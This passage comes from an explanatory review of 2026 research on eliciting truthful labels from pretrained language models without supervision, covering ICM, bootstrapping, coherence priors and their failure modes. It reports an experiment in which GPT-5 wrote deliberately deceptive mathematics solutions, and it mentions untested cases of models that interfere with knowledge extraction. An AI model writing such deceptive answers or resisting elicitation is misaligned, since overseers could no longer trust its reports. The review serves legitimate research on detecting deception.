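### Random labels do much of the work

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. The first prompts contained a few examples labelled at random, half "True" and half "False". These prompts closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many gold-labelled ones.

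Random labels don't systematically indicate which word goes with correct answers, so the meaning of "True" must have come from the model. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining can protect against relabelling. The examples probably helped mainly by showing the model what the task was and how to answer.

Another simple method is *bootstrapping*, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next. When Shrivastava and colleagues also made the labels logically consistent after each round, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. But when they increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods they tested gained less, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Larger training sets probably teach the model something new, which label-free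 methods can't do.

They also found that gold labels had influenced the TruthfulQA result. Wen and colleagues' consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by gold label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule required all four to get the same label, so a model that correctly labeled London as wrong would also label the other three correctly. The rule can correct many individual mistakes this way, though it doesn't reveal which group is true.

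Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs. A developer without gold labels would not have known to stop at 75%.

### Coherence as a prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains these methods by treating the pretrained model as a prior over whole sets of answers. It defines a set's *coherence* as the logarithm of the set's probability. The set's probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

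In their example, someone has a 30% chance of using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard and "other" each have a 35% chance on burgers, as do ketchup and "other" on fries. The most probable combination without mayonnaise has only a 17.5% chance, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though mayonnaise isn't the most likely answer to either question alone.

Coherence corresponds to the last column of the table about flipped labels, and ICM's mutual predictability to the column before it. Qiu and colleagues show that the two measures nearly agree when a few answers are enough to predict the rest. But for the imaginary reader, the small difference between them accounts for nearly all of the truth's advantage over its flip.

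Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about a developer who has some gold labels and chooses the set of answers that best fits them, with a penalty for sets that are improbable under the prior. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy for this method, which is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. They emphasize that a better worst-case guarantee doesn't prove that the method beats others in typical cases, and that they haven't compared it with alternatives.

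A simpler result in the paper shows how much the guarantee depends on gold labels. With N of them, accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. G is 1.44 plus twice the number of bits needed to describe the true answers under the prior. If this takes 100 bits and δ is 5%, the formula guarantees 80% accuracy with 10,000 gold labels, 36% with 1,000 and nothing with 400. ICM is supposed to work with none. And if the developer did have gold labels, a few of them could rule out a flip without any help from the prior.

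Qiu and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to the method with gold labels if the number of unlabelled questions is right for the amount of labelled data the prior has learned from. The pretraining text would then take the place of the gold labels. Their argument is heuristic and depends on two approximations they have not proved.

They also say that the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior, or the search may settle on a set that is coherent but false. This condition does not guarantee success. Suppose that a prior gives three sets of answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the second set is true. Its coherence is −1.51, which is above the average of −1.56, but the search would still choose the first set. The most coherent set is the true one only if the prior makes the truth more probable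 than every alternative.

One experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how a search for coherence can lead to something other than accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, each time seeing its other answers. After many rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis called it "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest.

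In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions helped the model predict one another more than the deceptive ones did, so a score based on this mutual predictability was higher for honest solutions. The experiment does not test a systematic lie, because applying one reversible code to all the solutions need not make them less predictable from one another.

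### Finding the opinions of a named group

ICM can also find labels that are not meant to be true. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) told a model which group to represent, such as Republicans or people in Jordan, used ICM to label survey answers accordingly, and then used those labels as examples for new questions. On a survey covering many countries, the model predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with gold labels. On American political questions, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Democrats and Republicans give opposite answers to some questions, so the same method must be able to find two contradictory sets of labels.

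When Mahbub and colleagues also replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random, accuracy on the two surveys fell by about eight points. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect. A model can apparently learn more from mistakes that fit a pattern than from unrelated ones, so labels can help teach a concept even when they are not especially accurate.

The results varied between groups. ICM's examples helped with Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. On three of four benchmarks, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none. When the model had little information about a group, asking people about the questions where its predictions were least certain worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

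### When another feature is more salient than truth

Mahbub and colleagues named the concept they wanted, and the model usually found it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested whether this still works when the data contain a more noticeable feature. The paper used bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping takes much less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. It also tested CCS and other truth probes.

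Some of their methods use *easy-to-hard generalization*. The developer trains a probe on an easy task with gold labels, in this case judging whether one number is larger than another, and hopes it also works on harder tasks.

The first tests used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues picked one at random and added a sentence in which a professor agreed with its answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

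Naming the right concept in the prompt often didn't help. LIAR is a set of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. When the prompt asked which comments in a set of online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

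ICM's formula suggests a reason. Suppose a model can predict labels that follow the professor with 99% confidence, but labels that follow the truth with only 90% confidence because the problems are hard. For 1,000 labels, the mutual predictability is −14.5 bits for the professor's answers and −152 bits for the true ones. The professor's answers therefore score about 138 bits higher, whereas the imaginary reader's preference for ordinary meanings was worth at most 6.6 bits. The professor's advantage also grows with every label. Real searches do not always find the highest score, and the professor's opinion did not completely determine the labels in Canavan and colleagues' tests. But the calculation suggests that a better search could make this problem worse.

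### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of true and false examples, but a developer looking for malicious code may have almost no malicious examples. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

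When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that features such as answer length caused trouble even when the data were balanced.

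These figures favour the probes trained without labels, because Canavan and colleagues used labelled data to choose those probes' directions, as Burns and colleagues had done.

Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On mathematics problems, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

The final challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share would be 100% if all the opinions had the same middling score, and 50% if scores for the opinions and solutions followed the same distribution. The share was below 60% for every method that used no labels for the task itself. With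 bootstrapping, the model ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a combination of many probes might include the right feature even if the most salient one was wrong. They built *ensembles* of 128 or 256 probes and added up their scores. In one version, they reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the rest more than half the time. This makes the probes consistent with one another, but it cannot show whether the whole ensemble is reversed.

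Another version weighted the probes by their accuracy on the easy labelled task. Compared with a probe at chance, one that ranked 90% of the easy pairs correctly got about 55 times the weight, and one that ranked only 10% correctly got about 1/55 of the weight. The easy labels can therefore both set the direction and help select a feature. Canavan and colleagues also tried training a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

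These methods sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. For example, ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the online comments. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract their knowledge.

### Truth and common belief

Pretraining seems to keep the meanings of "true" and "false" stable, since models used the words normally even after seeing random labels. It does much less to keep the model on the concept of truth itself. A developer who asks for reports of factual correctness may instead get reports of political leaning, with the labels for each leaning applied correctly.

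Widely shared misconceptions are an especially difficult case. If most writers believe a false claim, a pretrained model's training data will often include people calling it true, so the ordinary use of "true" favours the wrong answer. ICM scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions. This would be strong evidence that ICM can overcome them if gold labels hadn't determined the consistency groups. ICM can do better than people on the authorship task, but that task doesn't test a false belief that people confidently share. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, partly because the techniques may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

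Gold labels can distinguish truth from common belief only on claims that most people would get wrong, and whoever supplies the labels must get those claims right.
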